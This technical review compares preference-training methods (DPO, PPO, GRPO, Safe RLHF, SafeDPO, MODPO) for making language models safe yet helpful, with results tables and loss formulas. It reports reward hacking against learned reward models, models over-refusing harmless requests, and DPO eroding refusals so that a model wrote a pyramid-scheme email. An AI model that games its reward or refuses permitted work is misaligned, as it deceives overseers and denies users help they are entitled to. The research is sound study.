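| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO, starting from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
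| PPO, after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The Alpaca model wrote responses quite unlike those in SafeRLHF, so DPO adjusted the probabilities of text the model would rarely produce. Further SFT on the dataset's safe responses reduced this mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. The extra SFT barely changed PPO's safety rate, which was already near the maximum, but improved PPO's helpfulness. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, also found that a tiny model was safer and more helpful with SFT before DPO than with DPO alone, though on only 50 prompts per measure.

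Xu and colleagues next removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Such pairs train DPO to favour one unsafe response over another. Without them, the safety rate rose by nine points and helpfulness rose by about four, which put helpfulness above PPO's score from the Alpaca model. When the team also removed the pairs in which both responses were safe, the safety rate reached 95.8%, but helpfulness fell by more than five points. Only the labels on those pairs rewarded helpfulness, so the remaining data trained the model only for safety.

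After the same filtering removed both kinds of pair, PPO's safety rate was 94.9%, slightly below DPO's 95.8%, and its helpfulness dropped to −8.04. The PPO model often declined to answer because its reward model now rewarded only safety, and a refusal is always safe. This comparison is rough, since the unfiltered DPO and PPO runs that Xu and colleagues list beside it started from different SFT models. Still, the 44-point safety gap on the original data disappeared once every pair contained one safe and one unsafe response.

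PPO's advantage in this experiment was therefore that it could use the whole dataset. It produced a safe and fairly helpful model from the unfiltered pairs, while DPO needed filtering that removed helpful examples to reach a similar safety rate. This is probably because a reward model can learn from a pair of unsafe responses that one is less bad and still score both below a refusal. PPO then moves the policy towards refusing, even though neither response in the pair was a refusal.

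### What iterative DPO adds

Xu and colleagues started iterative DPO from the model trained with SFT on safe responses, and used a learned reward model to label the new responses in each round. The safety rate was 99.7% by the second round, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary to reach a high rate on this dataset.

But iterative DPO added both a reward model and fresh responses, so we can't tell which of them explains the improvement over plain DPO. Xu and colleagues could have separated the two by having people label the fresh responses, but they didn't.

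On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but never on helpfulness. After four rounds its helpfulness score was −2.96, while PPO from the same starting point reached 4.47. On the older Llama 1 7B, iterative DPO gave safe responses 100% of the time and PPO 98.6%, but PPO's helpfulness score was more than three points higher. Plain DPO had trailed PPO on both safety and helpfulness.

### Ordinary dialogue, and code

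Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, again with Llama 2 7B. On 100 queries, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Human judges preferred PPO's 45 times and DPO's 29 times, with 26 ties. PPO had a smaller lead over iterative DPO, 36 to 28, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The lead of 12 comparisons and the 44-point gap on safety measure different things, so they don't show that the reward model matters much more for safety. The safety gap is a difference in the share of responses that a classifier labels safe, while the lead comes from counting which of two responses GPT-4 preferred. The lead is also uncertain, since with 72 decided comparisons chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. GPT-4 judged only which response was more helpful, so its verdicts don't show whether PPO was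 safer on this dataset.

DPO could also trail PPO without safety data. When Xu and colleagues trained only on a part of HH-RLHF collected for helpfulness, DPO scored 0.544 with an independent reward model, barely above the SFT model's 0.532, while PPO scored 0.602.

The gap was widest in competitive programming. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the contest problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and the DPO model produced meaningless fragments of code and solved none. PPO's reward in this experiment came from running each program on test cases, not from a learned reward model. Much of its lead probably came from training on its own fresh attempts with reliable feedback, and nothing about that lead is specific to human values.

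### How far can we trust these results?

The evaluation may have favoured PPO. Xu and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness on SafeRLHF with scoring models that the dataset's creators had released. Neither method trained against these models, but PPO's reward model was fitted to the same dataset and probably shared some of their biases and errors. Iterative DPO would have had the same advantage over plain DPO.

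The tuning effort was unequal too. One aim of the study was to find settings that make PPO work well. Xu and colleagues ran PPO on the dialogue data for five epochs (passes over the data) and kept the version with the best validation score. They ran DPO for two epochs and chose the best batch size. This difference matters less for dialogue than for code, where the three techniques that the paper recommends for PPO made a large difference. On HH-RLHF, the same techniques raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and DPO was well behind at 0.611.

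Ivison and colleagues searched over settings for both methods, which makes their comparison more balanced. Neither paper reports repeating its main comparisons with different random seeds, so it's hard to know how much scores vary between otherwise identical runs. This variation could determine which method scores higher when the gap is half a point, as most are in the five-dataset experiment.

### What later comparisons found

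Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained the original LLaMA 7B on a mixture of general instructions and safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the same data for DPO, PPO and PPO's reward model. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered when it should have refused.

| Source of harmful requests | SFT | DPO | PPO | Best of 16, chosen by PPO's reward model |
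|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, also used in training | 17.4% | 1.9% | 6.1% | 13.3% |
| BeaverTails | 57.9% | 12.6% | 18.0% | 54.0% |
| DataAdvisor | 91.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 88.1% |

DPO was safer on two of the three sets, and none of the methods refused more than 2.2% of harmless requests. These figures come from sampling at a low temperature, which makes the output less random, but the ranking was the same at a higher temperature. Janiak and colleagues used only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The same selection had brought DPO level with PPO in experiments by Xu and colleagues. Janiak and colleagues also mixed in general instructions, so the model could still learn to be helpful.

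PPO might have been safer with different settings. Janiak and colleagues limited how far it could move from the SFT model because false refusals rose steeply beyond a certain point. On ordinary instructions, neither method was better overall. DPO's factual accuracy held up better on unfamiliar instructions, while PPO's responses were more concise.

LLaMA 7B is even older than Llama 2, and the choice of base model can matter greatly. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports results for DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with two later models. On a set of harmful instructions, Mistral 7B responded safely 45.2% of the time and Llama 3 8B 78.3%. The paper also modifies the training to improve the openings of responses. This method, POET, raised Mistral's rate to 82.1% without reinforcement learning. A developer who compared PPO only with unmodified DPO could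 easily overestimate what the reward model contributes.

Newer experiments give conflicting results on whether there is any gap for general instruction following. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three recent models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on versions of UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores responses out of ten, the three models averaged 6.17 before training, 6.18 after DPO, 6.18 after PPO and 6.13 after GRPO. Because training hardly changed the scores, this result can't show which method would do best after more intensive training.

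Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a very large gap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on real user prompts and scored responses with the same existing reward model for every method. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 27.3% before training. DPO raised it to 53.2% using responses from the starting model, and to 83.1% using responses that the current model wrote at every step. DPO still reached 81.6% when the responses were refreshed only every ten steps. GRPO reached 75.2%.

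The freshness of the responses can explain the 30-point difference between the two forms of DPO, whereas the reward model can't, because every method in this experiment had one. The experiment included no safety tests, but it undermines the other half of the common view, that DPO on a fixed dataset is sufficient for general helpfulness. DPO with fresh responses did better than GRPO here, although their order varied with the benchmark and the judge.

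Fresh responses may help less when a model almost never responds safely. If every response in a GRPO group is unsafe and receives the same score, the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group contains both kinds of response. If the model responds safely with probability p and writes G responses, it is

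P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model responds safely 1% of the time and writes eight responses to each prompt, about 8% of these groups will include a safe response. The other 92% have no safe response to steer the model towards safety. DPO doesn't have this particular problem because a fixed preference pair can include a refusal that the model would hardly ever write.

Chen and colleagues saw the effect of this in recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO reduced harmful responses to one set of dangerous requests from 38% to 33% but increased them on another set from 8% to 32%. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it reduced harmful responses to the first set from 52% to 19% but increased refusals of harmless requests from 0.4% to 25.6%. The team's own method also trains the model to imitate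 safe reference responses, and it treats harmful and harmless prompts separately. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the average error across three sets of harmful requests and one of harmless ones from 22.6% to 1.7%.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) used a similar combination in *f-GRPO and Beyond*. In their safety experiments, reinforcement learning on fresh responses was prone to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in a learned reward model. They reduced reward hacking by training on a weighted sum of two losses, one computed from the reward model's scores for fresh responses and the other directly from the preference pairs.

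## Why can direct training weaken a model's refusals?

DPO can make a model refuse dangerous requests less often, even when developers use it only to increase those refusals. The cause is likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls during direct training even though the training loss improves. How severe this is depends mostly on which preference pairs a developer trains on.

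### How the loss can improve as the preferred response gets rarer

DPO's loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen relative to that of the rejected one. The loss can decrease even when both log-probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls further. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.20 and β is 0.1.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | DPO loss |
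|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| After training, as intended | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.596 | 0.49 |
| After training, with displacement | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.49 |

The two outcomes have the same loss because the preferred response is 100 times as probable as the rejected one in both. In the last row, however, 0.299 of the probability has moved to responses that nobody labelled. This is harmless if those responses paraphrase the preferred one, but if they mean the opposite, training has made the model more likely to say the opposite of what was preferred.

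The loss also does little to reverse the fall. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO's updates shrink as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, which makes it hard to keep raising the probability of a safe response. With β at 0.1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in the update. The weight falls below 0.01 once the preferred response's log-probability has risen by 50 relative to the rejected one's.

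### Training "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

The loss permits displacement but doesn't require it, so something else must cause it. Earlier explanations included limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets and the initial SFT. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, removed most of these factors. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

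| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
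| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, training shifted probability to other ways of writing the preferred answer, such as without the capital letter. Answers that meant the opposite of the preferred one became more likely only when the preferred and rejected answers were similar.

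These reversals were mostly brief. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five training steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" with a space in front. Gemma-2B showed the reversal in only a few of its ten runs. A short reversal may still matter, because developers usually train on their preference data for only a few passes and could stop during the reversal.

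Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a model picks its next token. The model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible token by how well that token's vector lines up with the embedding. DPO moves the embedding towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's. If the two vectors are very similar, these movements largely cancel, and the remaining movement can be towards quite different tokens.

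Suppose, for simplicity, that each word has a single number instead of a vector, and that training can only shift the hidden embedding up or down the same scale. Since "No" has a higher number than "Never", training shifts the embedding up. A shift of one unit multiplies each word's probability by e to the power of its number, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

| Word | Number | Probability before | Probability after |
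|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| No | −2 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Never | −3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

DPO trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never". "No" went from 18 to 49 times as probable as "Never", so the loss improved, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

Measurements of real vectors, which have thousands of dimensions, fit this picture. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" measured 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it, so training on this pair moved the model mostly in directions unrelated to "No". Razin and colleagues also proved that, for one-token responses, the preferred token's probability can't fall if the hidden embedding is frozen.

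### A score for pairs that are too similar

For longer responses, the same analysis leads to the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. If H₊ is (2, 1), a rejected response with H₋ = (2, 2) gives a score of 1, and one with H₋ = (−1, 2) gives −5. The score is an approximation. The exact formula gives each term its own coefficient, and Razin and colleagues set all of them to one after finding that about 69% were positive.

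To test it, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by their scores, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so two responses can be worded differently and still be too similar for the model. UltraFeedback consists of general instructions, so displacement is not limited to safety data.

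### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the 450 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it was labeled the preferred response. Otherwise, an existing reward model, PairRM, chose between them.

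Llama and Gemma already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of the prompts DPO trained them to prefer one refusal to another. After one pass over the data, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. One prompt requested an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined twice before training, in almost the same words, but wrote the email afterward.

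Stale data can't explain this result, because each model had written its own pairs. Using a reward model to label most of the pairs didn't help either, since labelling ties at random led to similar results. In both respects the set-up resembles the first round of iterative DPO, but it had no check on responses outside the pairs. In PPO, once the policy began to write such emails, the reward model would score them, and a reasonably accurate one would score them below a refusal. Razin and colleagues did not run PPO on the same pairs, so we can only infer how much better it would have done.

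The training also used the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, and a lower rate might have done less damage. Pairs of two safe responses don't always cause a collapse. In the iterative DPO runs by Xu and colleagues, almost every pair after the second round must have contained two safe responses, yet the model stayed safe.

Researchers have since agreed that displacement is common, but not that it usually destroys refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for direct methods and links it to response pairs that the model represents as similar. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) found that DPO sharply lowered the probability of preferred responses but was still among the best methods for harmlessness across eight model families, though it also increased over-refusal. The models in that study had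 only basic instruction training, so they had probably not yet learned to refuse most dangerous requests before they were trained on an existing safety dataset.

### Are refusals more vulnerable than ordinary answers?

Refusals may be more vulnerable than ordinary answers for two reasons. First, refusals of the same request tend to be short and formulaic, so a pair of them is likely to score high on CHES. Second, the main alternative to refusing is complying, whereas a model that moves away from one workout plan will most likely write another, and few users would notice.

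The evidence for the first reason is decent. In the Llama data, pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both had higher scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates fell just as they had on the full dataset. The problem therefore comes from pairs whose responses are the same type, and a safety dataset with few refusals can contain many of them. Razin and colleagues did not compare the scores of refusal pairs with those of ordinary instruction pairs.

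The evidence for the second reason is weaker. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless for general instructions because DPO has worked well there, but they did not track where the probability went. They studied refusals partly because good and bad outcomes are easy to tell apart. Displacement could also make ordinary answers worse without anyone identifying it as the cause. Mathematics is probably vulnerable in the same way as refusals, since one wrong step spoils an otherwise correct solution.

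### Remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the loss to directly reward raising the probability of the preferred response. The second replaced the pairs with clearly distinct ones, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal that people had labelled. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The adjustment was needed because the plain score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer.

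| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma | The same, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| With an added SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| On distinct, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| On the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | A larger improvement than with the SFT term |

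Filtering worked even though the preferred responses still lost much of their probability. The models must have shifted to other refusals. Monitoring the refusal rate is therefore better than monitoring only the probability of preferred responses, which could raise a false alarm.

The filter discards most of the data, since 5% of this small dataset is fewer than 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Dropping only pairs of the same type might achieve much of the benefit, which fits the large safety gains that Xu and colleagues saw when they removed such pairs from SafeRLHF. A higher refusal rate could also mean that the model refuses everything. Razin and colleagues did not try to preserve helpfulness, whereas *DOG-DPO* (2026), which also trains on a selected subset of pairs, includes a test for over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts.

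Choosing more distinct pairs can also weaken refusals. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built safety pairs in several ways for the same 10,000 prompts and ran DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the response the highest harm score.

| Source of the pairs | Harmful responses, average of six models | Harmful responses, Llama-3.1-8B |
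|---|---|---|
| The model's own best and worst responses, chosen by a reward model | 14% | 16% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models, chosen by a reward model | 22% | 30% |
| The dataset's original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o's response preferred to the model's own | 54% | 56% |
| The dataset's preferred response preferred to the model's own | 57% | 64% |

When the preferred response came from GPT-4o, a simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly, and the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise superficial features of the source rather than what makes a response safe. They could not identify these features, because matching the pairs for length, format or relevance barely helped. Safety was best when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier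 to separate.

Like the models in the refusal experiment, the safest models here learned from their own responses. But the reward model picked the best and worst of several responses instead of ranking two, which probably produced more pairs with a real difference in safety. In a useful pair, therefore, one response is safe and the other is unsafe, with few other differences between them.

The same recipes, applied to general instructions, changed average scores on five standard tests by no more than about two points. The tests measured knowledge and common sense, which DPO hardly affects, rather than how well the models followed instructions, so these small changes are not strong evidence that direct training is more fragile on safety than on general instructions.

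### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

GRPO can have a similar effect. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, gave small models mathematics problems and updated them with a single GRPO step on each problem separately. For some problems, the probability of the correct solutions hardly rose, and for others it fell. The incorrect solutions to these problems were often nearly right, and GRPO penalises every token of an incorrect solution equally, including the steps it shares with a correct one.

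Ignoring the incorrect solutions altogether lowered one model's average score from 41.1 to 39.8, while removing the penalty only from the tokens most similar to those in correct solutions raised it to 41.9. This selective approach also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 33.9 to 36.3.

The damage can be worse when a model works in several steps. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to answer questions with a search engine. The probability of correct responses began to fall while the reward was still rising, then dropped sharply, and training collapsed within 300 steps in all four models. Late in training, about 60% of the incorrect responses had begun with a good search, which GRPO penalised along with the wrong answer. Adding a penalty for falls in the probability of correct responses prevented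 the collapse. PPO is comparatively stable on this kind of task, so not all reinforcement learning methods are equally prone to the problem.

Both experiments rewarded correct answers, and neither involved refusals. If the reward were 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, a group of eight refusals would produce no update. But a learned reward model would give the eight slightly different scores, and GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. This turns tiny differences into full-sized updates, some of which would make good refusals less likely. In principle, GRPO could therefore start to weaken refusals in the same way as DPO, but it would also sample the harmful responses as they became more common, and the reward model could then give them low scores.

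## How does each method balance helpfulness against safety?

Safety training has to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that resemble them, a mistake called over-refusal. The main practical argument for separate reward models is that developers can score helpfulness and safety separately, then decide how much weight to give each.

Balancing helpfulness against safety is difficult with either method when each pair of responses gets only one label. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organized answer. The full answer is more helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and the refusal is safer. An annotator who can pick only one winner has to weigh these two qualities, and the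 label doesn't show how they did it. If another annotator weighs them differently, their labels can contradict each other.

Dai and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 61.7% of the time when asked for a single overall preference. They agreed more often when asked about each quality separately, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Researchers who checked a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

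### Safe RLHF: a reward and a cost

Dai and colleagues at Peking University developed Safe RLHF, an early attempt to keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate throughout training. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked each pair of responses twice, once for each quality.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two responses, its loss is

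loss = −log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁·c₁) − log σ(s₂·c₂)

where s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on differences and so leaves the costs without a meaningful zero. The other two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, and this lets a developer set a limit.

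Ideally, no response would ever cost more than zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every response, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training looks for the policy with

the highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

To enforce the limit, PPO maximises reward − λ × cost, and the multiplier λ changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, gives an update rule that amounts to

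log λ(new) = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − d)

with α as a step size. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to 1.22. If the average cost is 2 below the limit, λ falls to 0.82.

Some invented scores show why the size of λ matters. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. For a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process, a full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. The table gives reward − λ × cost for each response.

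| λ | Dangerous request, full answer | Dangerous request, refusal | Harmless request, full answer | Harmless request, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | −0.7 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | −17 | 14 | 13 | 19 |

With λ at 0.1, the full answer scores higher than the refusal for both requests, and with λ at 5, the refusal scores higher for both. Only values between about 0.6 and 2 lead to the right choice for both requests. A developer who fixed λ in advance would have to find that range by trial and error, whereas Safe RLHF stops raising λ once the policy meets the limit.

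With the same numbers, if half the requests are dangerous and d is 0, the policy can meet the limit while answering 71% of the dangerous requests in full, because the low costs of its other responses bring the average down. Lowering d to −2 cuts this to 14%. Because d limits the average cost rather than the rate of harmful responses, developers have to find a suitable value by experiment. Later variants set stricter conditions. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

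### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model with basic instruction training, and ran the procedure three times. Each round used new labels and new responses from the current model, and from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. The share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human ratings, helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points and harmlessness by 238, which means that judges would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

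The Safe RLHF paper also tested parts of its method separately. PPO on single combined labels made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. Both used the same first-round responses, so the separate labels and the limit together probably explain the difference. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost was also much less effective.

Dai and colleagues tested seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, and all gave a worse balance than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is slightly surprising because, in theory, each limit has a fixed λ that leads to the same best policy, so the main benefit of an adjustable multiplier should be not having to search for that value. They may have missed the best value, or training may go better when λ changes.

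All of these comparisons were with other forms of reward-model training. They support using separate labels and an adjustable multiplier, but they don't show whether direct preference training would do as well with the same labels.

### Fixed weights with GRPO

Adding up scores with fixed weights is simpler, and some later work has returned to it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained a small reward model to score each response separately for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They averaged the scores and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on adversarial prompts.

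| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Meaningfulness before | Meaningfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 14 billion | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

These scores came from the same reward model used to train the policies, so the gains may be inflated. But a small human check also showed improvement, with three annotators preferring the trained 7-billion-parameter model's response on 72 of 100 prompts and the original model's on 10.

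Li and colleagues also trained the smallest model against a reward model that predicted only the combined score. Safety rose slightly further, to 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the model refused more often than it needed to. They think their main method balances the two better because it uses four separate scores. But GRPO receives a single number either way, so separate scores can help only by making that number more accurate. The differences are also small and come from one model. Li and colleagues ran neither PPO nor DPO, although they describe a comparison with both in their abstract.

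### SafeDPO: reversing the pairs that conflict

Direct training can use separate labels too. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the strict requirement that the policy never write an unsafe response, which Dai and colleagues had relaxed. It gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. This makes e^(r/β) zero in the formula for the optimal policy, so unsafe responses get no probability and the safe ones share all of it according to their helpfulness. This works only if the reference model gives safe responses some minimum probability for every prompt, which is a mild assumption because a refusal is always possible.

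With such a reward, any safe response scores higher than any unsafe one. SafeDPO applies this ordering to a dataset of helpfulness comparisons in which each response also has a safety label.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverses the pair |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops the pair |

The serial-killer pair falls in the second row, so the refusal becomes the preferred response. For filtered DPO, Xu and colleagues also dropped pairs in which both responses were unsafe.

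SafeDPO then trains on the new pairs with one addition to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) − Δ · (h(rejected) − h(preferred)))

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The safety margin Δ affects only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. With Δ at 10, such a pair keeps at least half of its maximum weight in the update until the gap in implicit reward reaches 10, while in plain DPO the weight is down to half at the start of training. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimal policy, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite with or without it. A finite margin only makes training push harder towards that gap. In practice the method was safe even with no margin, and a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

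SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or newly generated responses, but it needs a safety label for every response in its training data. Bi-factorial preference optimization, another direct method, also uses safety labels. It combines them with the helpfulness comparisons into a single ranking and trains on that.

### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs from the Safe RLHF project. Both started from the same SFT model. Five annotators then rated two responses from each model to 100 test questions.

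| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

SafeDPO and Safe RLHF differ on safety by about two responses in 200, so they are effectively tied. Both scored far below the SFT model on helpfulness because many of the questions were unsafe and the SFT model often answered them.

Kim and colleagues also ran XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests and 200 unsafe ones, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. The differences between methods were much clearer on this test. The methods included SACPO and its variant P-SACPO, direct methods that train for helpfulness and safety in separate steps.

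| Training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful responses, while Safe RLHF gave 31. But SafeDPO also refused 31 harmless requests, while Safe RLHF refused 8. The better choice depends on the product. SafeDPO might suit a children's homework helper, but a hospital whose staff ask about overdoses might prefer Safe RLHF because it refused fewer harmless requests.

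Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's over-refusal to its strict requirement, which rules out even slightly risky responses, whereas a limit on average risk would allow some. When DPO was trained on helpfulness labels, removing the pairs whose preferred response was unsafe raised the share of safe responses only from 14.5% to 26.5%. This suggests that SafeDPO's safety comes from reversing those pairs, which the model needs in order to learn that a refusal can beat a more helpful answer.

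DPO on harmlessness labels came close to Safe RLHF, giving six more harmful responses and refusing two more harmless requests. P-SACPO equalled Safe RLHF on the unsafe requests and refused fewer harmless ones, although Kim and colleagues used a released copy of P-SACPO rather than training it themselves. On this test, separate reward and cost models brought little or no advantage over direct training with suitable labels. The comparison leaves out part of what made the original Safe RLHF work, because every method was trained on a fixed dataset, while Dai and colleagues had collected new responses and new attack prompts in each round.

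### Multi-objective DPO: a reward model inside the loss

SafeDPO always puts safety first. A developer who wants to trade some of one quality for some of the other needs a weight. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) for this purpose. Its target is the policy that would be optimal for the combined reward

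w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_safe

As in DPO, the implicit reward of that policy equals the combined reward, apart from a constant that cancels within each pair. Solving for r_help and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model for helpfulness comparisons gives

loss = −log σ( [ r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) − (1 − w) · (r_safe(preferred) − r_safe(rejected)) ] / w )

MODPO avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer must still train a separate reward model for r_safe first. Balancing two qualities this way takes one reward model instead of the usual two.

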